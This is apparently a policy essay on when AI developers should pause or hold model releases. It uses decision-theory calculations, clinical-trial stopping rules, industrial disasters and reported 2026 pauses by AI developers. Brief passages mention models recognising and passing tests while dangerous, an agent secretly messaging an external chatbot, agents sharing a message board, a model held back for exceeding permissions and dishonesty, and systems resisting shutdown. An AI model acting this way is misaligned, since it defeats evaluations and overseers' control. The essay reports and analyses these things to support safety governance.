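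People can also write a safety case without seriously looking for danger. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the accident. BAE had left many of the listed hazards open or unclassified. Haddon-Cave blamed a general belief that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, much as Mulloy had relied on 24 earlier launches.

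The burden of proof has little effect unless someone is willing to reject a weak case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers could use safety cases for their own decisions and regulators could use them to check compliance. When a developer both writes and judges the case, the result depends heavily on its own standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported in August 2026 that Anthropic did not think it needed to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. OpenAI announced a pause a few days later. Both companies could have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but each had accepted its own argument.

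In the Thursday example, the developer could make a much stronger case by proposing a more limited release. The evidence might well be enough to launch to fifty known customers with the old filter and no hacking tools. It would not be enough to release the model to everyone with the new filter, and it would fall far short of justifying publication of the weights.

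## How much evidence is enough to stop

The evidence needed to stop a release depends on how serious a mistake would be, and a mistake about a model with fifty customers is usually less serious than one about a model that everybody can use. Under a simple rule from decision theory, someone who expects no further evidence should stop the release when the probability of harm, multiplied by its size, exceeds the loss from stopping.

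Suppose releasing a model would do $5,000 million of damage if it is dangerous. Withdrawing it for good would cost $200 million, counting both the company's losses and those of the people it would have helped. These amounts are invented. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it does $5,000*p* million of damage on average. That equals the cost of withdrawal when *p* is 4 percent, so the company should release the model if *p* is lower and withdraw it if *p* is higher.

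The safety lead therefore doesn't have to believe the model is probably dangerous to stop it. Someone who is 95 percent sure it is safe should still stop it, because the remaining 5 percent chance of danger creates an expected loss of 250. An executive who waits until danger is more likely than not is treating a withdrawal as if it were as bad as the disaster.

### What a two-week hold buys

In the Thursday example, the outside evaluator will provide more evidence the following week. Suppose a two-week hold costs 20 and allows time for a test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of safe ones. The company will withdraw the model if the test flags it and release it otherwise.

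In 1,000 launches like this one, each with a 2 percent chance that the model is dangerous, about 20 models would be dangerous. The test would catch 18 of them and miss two, and it would also flag 98 of the 980 safe models. Holding each launch for the test costs the company 20. Withdrawing the 116 flagged models adds an average of 23.2 per launch, and the two missed models add 10. The average total is 53.2 per launch, compared with 100 for releasing at once and 200 for withdrawing at once.

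The same calculation for any *p* is

20 + 200 × (0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*)) + 5,000 × 0.1*p* = 40 + 660*p*

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Release now | Withdraw now | Hold, then follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 | 200 | 43.3 |
| 2% | 100 | 200 | 53.2 |
| 10% | 500 | 200 | 106 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 200 | 238 |

The hold is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 0.9 and 24 percent. A 1 percent chance of danger therefore justifies a hold, but with this test available, the company would need to see a chance of at least about 24 percent before it withdrew the model without waiting. A hold needs less evidence than a permanent refusal because it costs less and the company can reconsider once it knows more.

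*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes a related argument about technologies that people can't take back. It distinguishes learning by waiting, which delays the benefits, from learning by doing, which may spread a harmful technology before anyone knows it is harmful. Restraint now is valuable partly because it lets people stop later if they get bad news, which they can't do once a model's weights are public.

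In the example, 98 of the 116 models that the company withdraws are safe. Following the test is still the best policy, because each missed disaster is as bad as 25 wrong withdrawals. But the safety team's stops are right only about 16 percent of the time, so the team would look bad to anyone who judged it by that rate.

### Tests that are not worth waiting for

A hold without testing only adds the cost of waiting. At 2 percent, the company pays 20 to wait and still faces the same expected loss of 100, for a total of 120.

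A bad test can be worse than none. If the test flags half of all models whether or not they are dangerous, following it results in a net loss of 170, because the company withdraws hundreds of safe models and still releases half of the dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, the test has to catch at least 41 percent of dangerous models for the hold to be better than releasing at once. With a catch rate of 90 percent, the hold remains better until the false-alarm rate reaches about 34 percent.

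These limits matter because a model may recognise a test and behave well during it. If half the dangerous models that the test would have caught pass it instead, the catch rate drops from 90 to 45 percent, and the loss from holding rises to 96.4, almost as high as the loss from releasing at once. Before asking for a two-week hold, the safety lead should be able to name the test, say which results would change the decision, and explain why a dangerous model would probably fail the test.

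### Committees that know more than the sponsor

In clinical trials, people have long decided whether to continue before all the evidence is in. The sponsor of a large drug trial, usually the drug's manufacturer, often appoints a data monitoring committee of outside doctors and at least one statistician. The committee meets at intervals, compares the patients who received the drug with those who didn't, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop.

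According to the FDA's draft *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), the committee is often the only group that sees these comparisons. An independent statistician prepares the figures and presents them in a closed session. The sponsor can attend an open session on matters such as recruitment, but should not see how the two groups of patients are doing. Someone who knew the drug was ahead might recruit different patients or change the analysis.

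This reverses the usual information gap, because a drug company learns about its own trial from the committee that oversees it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company keeps formal authority over the trial, but the committee has much of the real authority.

An AI developer couldn't copy this completely, because its engineers need to see how a model failed in order to fix it. But it could send the results of some tests only to a safety committee until the committee has made its recommendation. Engineers who never see those tests can't tune the model to pass them, even by accident, and an executive can't cancel a test halfway because the early results look bad.

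The committee in a clinical trial looks at the drug's benefits as well as its harms. The FDA wants it to see both, since a side effect that would be unacceptable in a useless drug may be tolerable in one that saves lives. This is one answer to the worry that a safety body will ignore what people lose when it stops something. Besides continuing or ending the trial, the committee can suggest a lower dose, exclude the patients most at risk, or suspend treatment until someone resolves a particular uncertainty.

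The committee usually only recommends whether to stop a trial. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a typical arrangement. The trial would test whether treating a symptomless infection in pregnancy prevents premature births. An independent committee would review the results when half of the women's outcomes were known, and a steering group would then decide whether to stop. A sponsor would find it awkward to reject such a committee's advice, because the committee has seen the data and the sponsor hasn't. US rules also require the sponsor to investigate whether a recommendation about serious side effects reveals anything it must report to the FDA.

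Researchers who follow *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing clinical trial protocols, state in advance who will see the interim results and who will make the final decision to end the trial. AI developers could answer both questions in two sentences, which would clear up much of the confusion about who can stop what.

### What happens when people keep looking

Someone who checks the evidence repeatedly is more likely to see something alarming by chance. Suppose two cancer treatments are equally good. Researchers who compare them once at the 5 percent level will wrongly declare a difference in one trial out of 20. If they instead check five times as the results come in and stop at the first apparent difference, the chance of a false alarm is about 14 percent (Pocock 1978, *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*). It is 19 percent with ten checks and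 32 percent with 50.

Early results swing widely because they rest on few patients. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) simulates a trial of two treatments that each worked 30 percent of the time. About 40 percent of the way through, one group had 45 successes and the other had 29, a difference that would count as significant in a single test. At the end, one group still had 16 more successes, but the groups had grown so much that chance could easily explain the difference.

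Statisticians deal with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. They measure this evidence with a *p*-value (unrelated to the *p* above), the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. Smaller values are stronger evidence. Three well-known sets of limits work as follows for five evenly spaced looks.

- Pocock's limit is the same every time, at about 0.016.
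- The Haybittle-Peto limit is 0.001 for the first four looks and 0.05 for the last.
- The O'Brien-Fleming limits start out extremely strict and loosen as patients accumulate, ending at about 0.04.

Pocock's limit makes it easier to stop a trial early but harder to reach significance at the last look. He applied it to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. At the fifth and last look, tumours had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other. This difference would have been significant in a single test, but it missed Pocock's stricter limit, so he described the result as interesting but inconclusive. It would have been significant under either of the other two methods, which save most of their allowance for the last look.

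A safety lead who watches a dashboard every day has the same problem. If they stop work whenever a number looks unusual, they will eventually stop it for no reason. The opposite mistake may be more tempting at an AI developer, where people can repeat a test until the model passes. If a test catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time and each attempt is independent, the model has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The developer should decide beforehand how many times to run the test, and count every result.

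### Why harm needs less proof than benefit

Trial committees generally require stronger evidence to stop a trial because a drug works than because it harms people. If researchers stop early because they wrongly conclude that a drug works, doctors may give it to thousands of patients for years. Wrongly stopping for harm mainly means losing a possibly useful drug, which someone may be able to test again. Waiting for stronger evidence of harm also exposes more patients to the drug each month. The FDA therefore considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit.

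An exception is when the drug seems to be saving lives but may also be causing, say, heart trouble. The committee may then want to measure the heart trouble more precisely before it deprives people of the benefit. This is consistent with the basic stopping rule, because the greater the benefit lost by stopping, the higher the probability of harm needed to justify it.

For AI, this supports different standards for imposing a hold and lifting it. A doubtful test result or a few uneasy testers might be enough to pause a launch, but a claim that the danger has gone should have to hold up under the tests the company chose to check it. A developer about to withdraw a model that hospitals already depend on is closer to the exception, and has reason to find out more first if it can do so quickly.

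### Limits fixed in advance and judgement on the day

Trial committees choose their limits before they see any results. Many AI developers have tried something similar by attaching promises to their capability thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls these promises if-then commitments.

Fixed limits help most when people are under pressure. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so nobody has to choose the threshold during a panic. NASA's managers could not have complained on the eve of the Challenger launch that a temperature limit was new if both sides had signed it a year earlier.

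However, people can only set limits for dangers they have thought of, which is why none covered the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Even in medicine, where the dangers are better understood, statisticians rarely rely on limits alone to decide whether to stop a trial. Ciolino and colleagues call the limits guidelines that the committee should weigh with everything else it knows about the trial. Pocock expected the final decision to be subjective, since doctors would also consider earlier experience and results from other hospitals.

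People also learn to get round a fixed limit, for example by choosing an easier test. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that rules "relocate" discretion to whoever defines, measures and verifies the trigger. They expect people to game any trigger as soon as it matters, and would have a supervisor keep the raw logs and publish every change to how the developer counts.

Some limits are weak from the start. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most developers compare what a new model enables with what existing AI systems already enable. Under that test, each model can be only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger keeps growing. Many policies also don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert, and a test that considers only novices may understate what a skilled hacker could do with the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*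 (2026) criticizes companies for setting thresholds ad hoc and with little justification, and proposes translating them into common numerical minimums that outsiders can audit.

A sensible compromise is to make the limit binding in one direction. Crossing it would automatically start a hold that nobody could lift without giving written reasons, so executives could no longer argue about the limit on launch day. The safety lead could still ask for a hold below the limit over an unforeseen problem.

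Limits can also change as evidence arrives. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a policy in which a regulator caps how far a company may expand a technology in each period, then raises the cap or keeps it in place depending on what people have learned. In their model, this policy gives the regulator the best worst-case outcome when it doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what the company wants. Under some further conditions, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that a technology is either good or bad and that the regulator can enforce the cap. The result therefore supports releasing a model in steps more than it helps with choosing the steps.

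### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

Nobody knows the probability of danger precisely enough to put it at 2 percent. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from millions of houses, but there is no large record of comparable AI launches. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points to the many ways of releasing a model and to uncertainty about what happens afterward.

The example doesn't require a precise estimate of the risk, because holding is the best choice anywhere between 0.9 and 24 percent. Colleagues who put the risk at 1 percent and 20 percent can therefore agree to wait. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.1 and 5 percent can use the average, 2.55 percent, because the expected loss from each option changes linearly with the probability. But the case for holding also depends on the test's catch rate, which is just as uncertain.

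The harm is also hard to quantify. If the possible damage were ten times larger, the hold would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.09 percent or higher, and above about 3 percent the company should withdraw the model at once. If the damage were 100 times larger, immediate withdrawal would be best even at 2 percent, because a test that misses one dangerous model in ten would leave too much risk. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies stopping everything, so the calculation can't help in choosing between two models.

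One alternative is to limit the probability of the worst outcomes without estimating how much harm they would do. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, discusses a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would create a risk of about 11 percent, which many people would find shocking. Somebody would still have to choose the cap and estimate whether a company is below it.

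Developers often reassure people by listing many tests, but a long list is reassuring only if the tests fail for different reasons. If three tests each miss 10 percent of dangerous models independently, all three will miss the same dangerous model one time in a thousand. If they all miss the same models, perhaps because those models can tell they are being tested, that rises to one in ten. At a 2 percent prior that a model is dangerous, the expected damage from missed models is 0.1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The safety lead should therefore ask what could fool all the tests at once.

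Finally, rivals may release similar models during the hold. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a competitor's equally dangerous model would cause the same harm anyway. Releasing the company's own model then adds only 50 in expected damage, and holding costs 48.2, so holding is only slightly better than releasing. That advantage would disappear if customers moved to the competitor and made the hold more expensive.

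Every company can reason this way, and if they all do, they will all release. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* notes that one company's protections are less effective when others don't match them. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) draws on experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a simulated climate catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. Those players were not AI companies, but the experiments give developers a reason to agree on triggers and tell one another how they will respond.

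Competition is a stronger objection to a long pause in development than to a short hold on one release. Gan cites an AI Futures Project estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped improving its models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also presents a model in which a leader can pause alone for about 12 months before a follower overtakes it, although the model's calibration largely builds in that figure. A two-week hold would use about 4 percent of a year, even if all development stopped during the hold. A single company may have a much smaller lead over its nearest domestic competitor, so it could lose customers well before its country lost the lead.

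The value of a pause that lasts many months depends on whether safety researchers can use the time. In Gan's main scenario, they need at least 17 months with all of the company's computing power to make the final model safe enough, and the development schedule allows 30 months in total. If their work were half as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both the safety limit and the deadline. His figures are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, because nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

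### How long a hold should last and what it should cover

The length of a hold should depend on the test. If the model has a 2 percent chance of being dangerous, the test in the example is worth $66.8 million before counting the delay. At a cost of $10 million a week, the company could wait up to six and a half weeks for it, but shouldn't wait that long if a two-week test is nearly as good. Suppose a four-week version caught 99 percent of dangerous models instead of 90 percent. With $5,000 million at stake, the four-week hold would cost $64.6 million in total, compared with $53.2 million for the two-week hold. With $50,000 million at stake, the longer hold would be well worth it, costing $73.6 million compared with $143.2 million.

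Weaker evidence can justify a narrower hold because less is lost by waiting. If the company launched on Thursday and held back only the hacking tools, the loss from waiting might drop from 20 to 5. The hold would then be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.6 percent or higher. The hold still has to cover whatever creates the danger. Gan separates the risk of building a stronger model from the risk of keeping an existing one in use, and a pause in building doesn't reduce the second risk. Delaying the launch doesn't reduce it either if employees are already using the model.

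Some policies leave the end of a hold unclear. Under one company's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company will pause over a risk it can't reduce "until the point at which mitigation practices evolve to meet the risk". This wording sets no time limit. A better stop order would name the test, the person running it, the result that would allow the release, and a deadline for the decision. If the deadline passes without a decision, the hold should lapse only for a small launch that the company can undo.

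A late test is a common reason to ask for more time. Neither the money already spent on waiting nor repeated promises that the results are two weeks away should affect the answer. In the example, another two weeks is worth paying for only if the test has at least a 30 percent chance of finishing in that time. If the evaluator has already missed three deadlines, the chance may be lower than that.

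Test results can also justify renewing a hold. If the test clears the model, the probability of danger falls to about 0.2 percent, and a second hold would cost more than it saved. If the test flags the model, the probability rises to about 16 percent. A second hold with a different test of the same quality would then cost about 142, compared with 200 for withdrawing the model immediately. If the second test clears the model, the two results cancel out and the probability returns to 2 percent, so another hold looks attractive. The holds can continue only while people have new tests that don't share the weaknesses of the old ones. Once nobody can name such a test, the company can expect no more evidence and should withdraw the model if the probability of danger is still above 4 percent.

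## Whether stop rights are used, and whether the stops hold

Even when the calculation favours holding a release, someone has to ask for the hold while everyone else is preparing to launch. Safety researchers have studied why workers who have the right to stop work often don't use it, mostly in industries with dangers such as gas leaks and bad runway approaches. AI developers have a much shorter record with stop rights, and most of what the public knows about it comes from the developers themselves.

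### Workers who could stop and carried on

In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) report on ten focus groups with workers in the liquefied petroleum gas industry. They conclude that stopping an unsafe task depends on much more than one worker's willingness to do so. In *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021) summarise the findings, saying that people feared their colleagues' reactions, disagreed about what counted as dangerous and worried about their own credibility. Job security also mattered. A written stop-work policy helped because workers could give it as their reason for stopping.

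Focus groups can show what reasons people give, but not how often they stop. Havinga and his colleagues tried to learn this through observation. Havinga spent three months at a water utility, partly riding in its repair trucks, and followed six crews with ten operators in total.

The crews often stopped work, giving up at least one job on more than half of the days he observed. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half of their jobs. The reason might be that another crew had better tools, or that the repair would cut off people's water at dinner time. The operator called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and drove to the next one. Nobody expected the operators to justify this, and they didn't think of it as a decision about safety.

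The formal safety rules had less effect. Crews filled in a checklist before hazardous work and were supposed to cancel the job if they couldn't meet a requirement. All but one crew thought some item on their list was impossible to satisfy, but they carried on because the next crew would have had the same problem. Havinga saw only one stop that followed a checklist requirement. An operator found that a job was inside a rail corridor and asked for a rail observer, and stopping made the job safer.

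Havinga and colleagues defined a stop broadly, as any job that a crew didn't finish as planned. The crews were also more reluctant to stop when stopping was disruptive, such as when they had already dug a hole or no replacement crew was free. A product launch is more like those cases, but a developer can make stopping easier by preparing an alternative in advance. If the engineers kept the old filter ready to run, the safety lead could propose on Wednesday that they launch with it, and nobody would have to call off Thursday's launch.

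### Speaking up in the cockpit

In *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021) examined cockpit transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018. In all but two, a member of the flight crew had spoken up about a hazard. This is evidence against the common explanation that accidents happen because somebody saw the danger and kept quiet.

In 33 of the accidents, colleagues repeatedly ignored or rejected the warnings. On Kalitta flight 808, the flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the rest of the crew looked for a strobe light that would guide them to the runway. The aircraft stalled and crashed. In 82 accidents, the crew responded well to every concern but still crashed. On one US Air Force flight, the co-pilot pointed out a lot of birds and the captain agreed, but the crew had no time to avoid the birds, and 24 people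 died.

The sample contains only accidents, so it can't show how often a warning prevented one. Noort and colleagues also report that crews listened less to junior members, and that listening improved after airlines began teamwork training in the early 1980s. The test statistics printed for these two results don't match the stated significance levels, so both need checking.

A co-pilot who raises a concern is usually advising the captain. On Aeroflot flight 9981, the co-pilot asked to abandon a dangerous landing, but the captain questioned him first and agreed too late. Many airlines now let either pilot order a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away. Their rules also require a go-around when an approach is unstable, such as when the aircraft is too fast or too high near the runway.

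Flight data show how often pilots should have used their right to abandon a landing. In 2017 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit organisation, reported that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches led to a go-around. The pilots had the authority to go around, a fixed limit and instruments that showed they had crossed it. Most of the other approaches ended in a safe landing, which probably taught the pilots that the limit was too strict. A safety lead who watches several rushed launches go well could easily draw the same conclusion.

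### The pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig was preparing to leave a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. They had pumped cement into the bottom of the well and needed to know whether it kept out the oil and gas. A crew can check this with a negative pressure test, in which they replace some of the heavy drilling fluid with lighter seawater so that the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure outside. They then release the remaining pressure and close the well. If the pressure climbs again, something is leaking in.

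The crew released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, but it rose again each time, finally to about 1,400 pounds per square inch. Yet the kill line, a smaller pipe into the same well, showed no pressure and no flow. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout* relays one explanation from the commission President Obama appointed, that fluid left over from the cement job may have clogged the kill line.

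The people on the rig discussed the two readings and decided to trust the kill line. They attributed the pressure in the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which the heavy fluid higher up supposedly pressed on a rubber seal. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Gulf oil spill*, the commission's investigators found nobody in the industry who would confirm that this effect exists. The crew accepted the test at about 8 p.m. and kept removing the heavy fluid that was holding back the oil and gas. The rig exploded less than two hours later, killing 11 people.

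According to BTW Media, the crew employed by Transocean, the rig's owner, had stop-work authority three years before US regulators required it. The same article cites testimony that BP's well-site leader had the final decision on the test, so a driller with doubts could have thought that judging the result was somebody else's job. BTW Media is a little-known source, so these details deserve some caution, but they fit the commission's finding that a debate took place and ended in agreement.

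The crew also had no agreed way to tell whether the test had failed. Neither BP nor Transocean had internal procedures for running or interpreting it, and regulators didn't require the test. If a written rule had treated any returning pressure as a failure, the crew would have had to justify going ahead.

A knowledgeable BP engineer who might have read the test correctly was visiting the rig. The commission, quoted in Claims Journal (2011), concluded that if anyone had consulted him or another engineer onshore, "the blowout might never have happened". The crew could have reached him without stopping work for long.

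The test was one of several chances to prevent the disaster. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer Failure Analysis Report* lists four failures in a row. The cement didn't seal the well, the test didn't reveal this, the crew didn't notice the flow until gas and oil had nearly reached the surface, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, didn't close the well in time. Accepting the test result gave the crew a reason to explain away later signs of trouble.

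### Piper Alpha's neighbours

On the night of 6 July 1988, leaking gas exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, whose crews could see that it was on fire. Both platforms kept producing oil long after the first explosion. This kept up the pressure in the shared pipeline, so oil flowed back out of broken pipes on Piper Alpha and fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

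Accounts of the accident usually say that Claymore's manager delayed shutting down because he believed he needed permission from shore. Restarting production would also have been slow and expensive. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, had the strong impression that the senior staff on both platforms were unprepared for an emergency of this kind. An earlier shutdown might not have saved Piper Alpha, because high-pressure gas pipelines also burst. But the managers did not need to know how much a shutdown would help before they stopped feeding the fire.

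A cloud company that runs a copy of a developer's model could end up in Claymore's position. If the developer switches off its own service after an incident, the cloud company may keep running its copy because its contract requires it to and nobody has told its night shift that they are allowed to stop. To prevent this, the developer would need to agree beforehand with every such company on who can shut down what without calling first.

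### Stops that came undone

A stop can also fail after somebody has used it. Perez recounts how an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic on 5 July 2013. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters tried to make the train safer by cutting off its fuel and switching off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, but nobody checked what was holding it in place. With the locomotive off, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

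OpenAI's stop in early July 2026 failed for a similar reason, because the people responsible for restarting the hacking tests did not know about the agents' message board.

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX held much better. China grounded it on 11 March 2019, Europe a day later, and the FAA a day after that, all before investigators had established the cause of the second crash. The FAA's order had no end date. It stayed in force until November 2020, when the agency specified the changes each aircraft needed before it could fly again, so airlines could not get their aircraft back just by waiting.

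After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling, but a federal judge blocked the order, objecting that officials had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. Officials withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Perez cites an estimate that deepwater permits fell by about 71 percent, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Anyone who halts a whole industry because of one accident should expect a challenge and will need to explain why the danger extends to everyone the order affects.

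### What happened in 1,213 AI incidents

Perez looked for stops in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently code 1,400 incidents under written rules. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nobody stopped the system while the harm was occurring. Perez didn't count withdrawals made after the harm was over. For example, a security robot knocked down a child in a shopping mall in 2016 and kept patrolling, and the mall took its robots out of service only days later.

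For each of the 972 incidents, Perez also judged what was missing. Out of every 100 incidents in the full sample:

- about 20 ended in a stop;
- in 28, somebody could have used an available stop but didn't;
- in 42, the technology existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it or require its use;
- in 10, somebody would first have had to build the technology.

A built-in technical cut-off accounted for only 32 of the 241 stops. In the other 209, companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government bodies intervened in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34.

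Perez classified 120 of the incidents as involving an agentic system, one that acts over many steps with little supervision. Somebody stopped the system in 32 percent of these, compared with 18 percent of incidents involving non-agentic tools. Many of the agentic systems were vehicles and robots, so this doesn't show that people could reliably stop a group of software agents. Only two incidents in the whole sample involved a system that resisted being stopped.

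These figures depend on difficult judgements. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 percent of incidents. Because most incidents had no stop, two coders assigning labels at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 63 percent of the time. The models agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez resolved the disagreements under his own rules and handled the disputed cases about agents and physical harm himself. He also re-examined 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed five.

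The figure for missing authority is particularly sensitive to how Perez sorted the cases. He classed the spread of deepfakes and similar content across platforms as a legal gap, although he also noted that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to the screening problem would move many cases into the technical group.

The database also leaves out most stops that prevent harm. If a safety lead holds a launch and the engineers repair the filter, no harm occurs and nobody reports an incident. The 80 percent figure therefore describes how people respond once an AI system is causing reported harm, and it can't show how often safety staff hold back a release or how often they should.

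### What AI developers have stopped

Before launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, *The Washington Post* reported. Employees said the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

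*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that the first results had been based on incomplete data, and that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive under OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published rating for persuasion was "medium", and its policy allowed it to release models with that rating. Outsiders can't determine which assessment was right, but a hold of a week or two would have let OpenAI finish the analysis before the launch.

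In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, it would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Because the new policy also considers what other companies are doing, an employee who correctly judged the safeguards too weak could have no promise to invoke.

The rest of 2026 brought several actual stops.

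| Date | What stopped | Who decided | On what evidence | How long | What allowed the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The US government; Anthropic then withdrew both from everyone | One demonstrated way round the safeguards | Until 1 July for Fable 5's full return | The government eased its restrictions after Anthropic blocked the bypass |
| June | Full release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, under protest, at the government's request | The government's cybersecurity concerns | Until about 9 July | Not reported |
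| 7 August | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI | It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Varied between jobs | OpenAI moved the work into more secure environments |
| August | Some reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's largest planned run | OpenAI | The Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI required the work to meet new safety standards |
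| 20 September | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | OpenAI | An agent got a message to an external chatbot | Until 1 October | OpenAI investigated and added two layers of blocks |
| September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Shortcomings in staying within permissions and in honesty | No end date reported | Not reported |
| 30 November (announced) | Early training of Anthropic's next model, and general release of new advanced models | Anthropic | A precaution, with no specific danger reported | Six weeks for training; no end date reported for releases | Not reported |

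The November delays are unusual because Amodei said no particular safety or security risk had prompted the delay in training. According to Scripps News, the company postponed early training of its next model from November to January. It is using the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment work (making models behave in line with human values) and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights from theft.

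Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help research future ones. The wait starts automatically, so nobody has to accuse a colleague of rushing. It is useful only if staff test the model during those 14 days, and somebody would still need the power to extend it if a test goes badly.

In every row except the first two, the developer chose both when to stop and when to restart. OpenAI's conditions in September were fairly specific, and it reported meeting them, but it also judged whether those conditions were enough. Its July restart of the hacking tests shows how that kind of judgment can go wrong even when people are trying to be careful.

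### Stops that safety staff imposed

None of these accounts describes safety staff blocking executives who wanted to go ahead. The government imposed one stop and requested another, and the developers' leaders announced the rest. Safety staff may well have persuaded those leaders. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained why the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Mia Glaese, who defended the August halt, oversees both research and safety. If they changed the other executives' minds, they succeeded as advisers, but that doesn't show what would have happened if those executives had refused.

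A company has little reason to publicise a dispute between its safety staff and its chief executive. If a safety lead vetoed an October launch and the engineers fixed the model by November, customers might never know that the launch had been planned for October. The public record therefore can't show that such stops never happen.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has formal power to halt a release. In November 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted one or required changes, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could protect trade secrets and still publish, after a year's delay, how many releases it had delayed and what had to change before they went ahead.

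Axios reported in November 2026 that staff had doubts about unreleased models. Such doubts stop a release only if someone acts on them, and people may prefer not to act alone. Perez notes that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement in July calling for an international capacity to pace automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so people with real power inside these companies evidently thought their own power to stop was not enough.

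### Competition and the costly stops of 2026

Competition is the most common explanation for why a developer would not stop. Anthropic's February policy directly links competition to the decision not to stop, and OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. If a safety lead asks for a week's hold, granting it may mean letting a rival release first.

Competition did not prevent AI companies from stopping in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused training twice and held back a model it had already built. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and announced delays to its launches 11 days later, when new shareholders were watching closely. Amodei called the delays costly. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so a company can stop without a written promise, but the decision is then left to whoever is in charge at the time.

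Several things made these stops easier than usual. The break-in at Hugging Face had embarrassed the industry and drawn in the government, so carrying on as before was risky too. Both companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so each lost less to the other. Anthropic delayed training before it had spent most of the money on its next model, and it kept releasing updates to its existing ones. OpenAI could keep selling Astra after it shelved the next version.

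Competition therefore probably affects which stops a company will accept more than whether it will ever stop. A company can more easily accept a stop of a few weeks, especially after a public scandal and when it has another product to sell. The hardest stop to accept is a long hold on the company's best model, based on partial evidence, while a rival launches and nothing has visibly gone wrong. None of the stops in 2026 met all of these conditions. The stop on GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, but OpenAI had test results that counted against the model.

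### Why the number of stops is a poor measure

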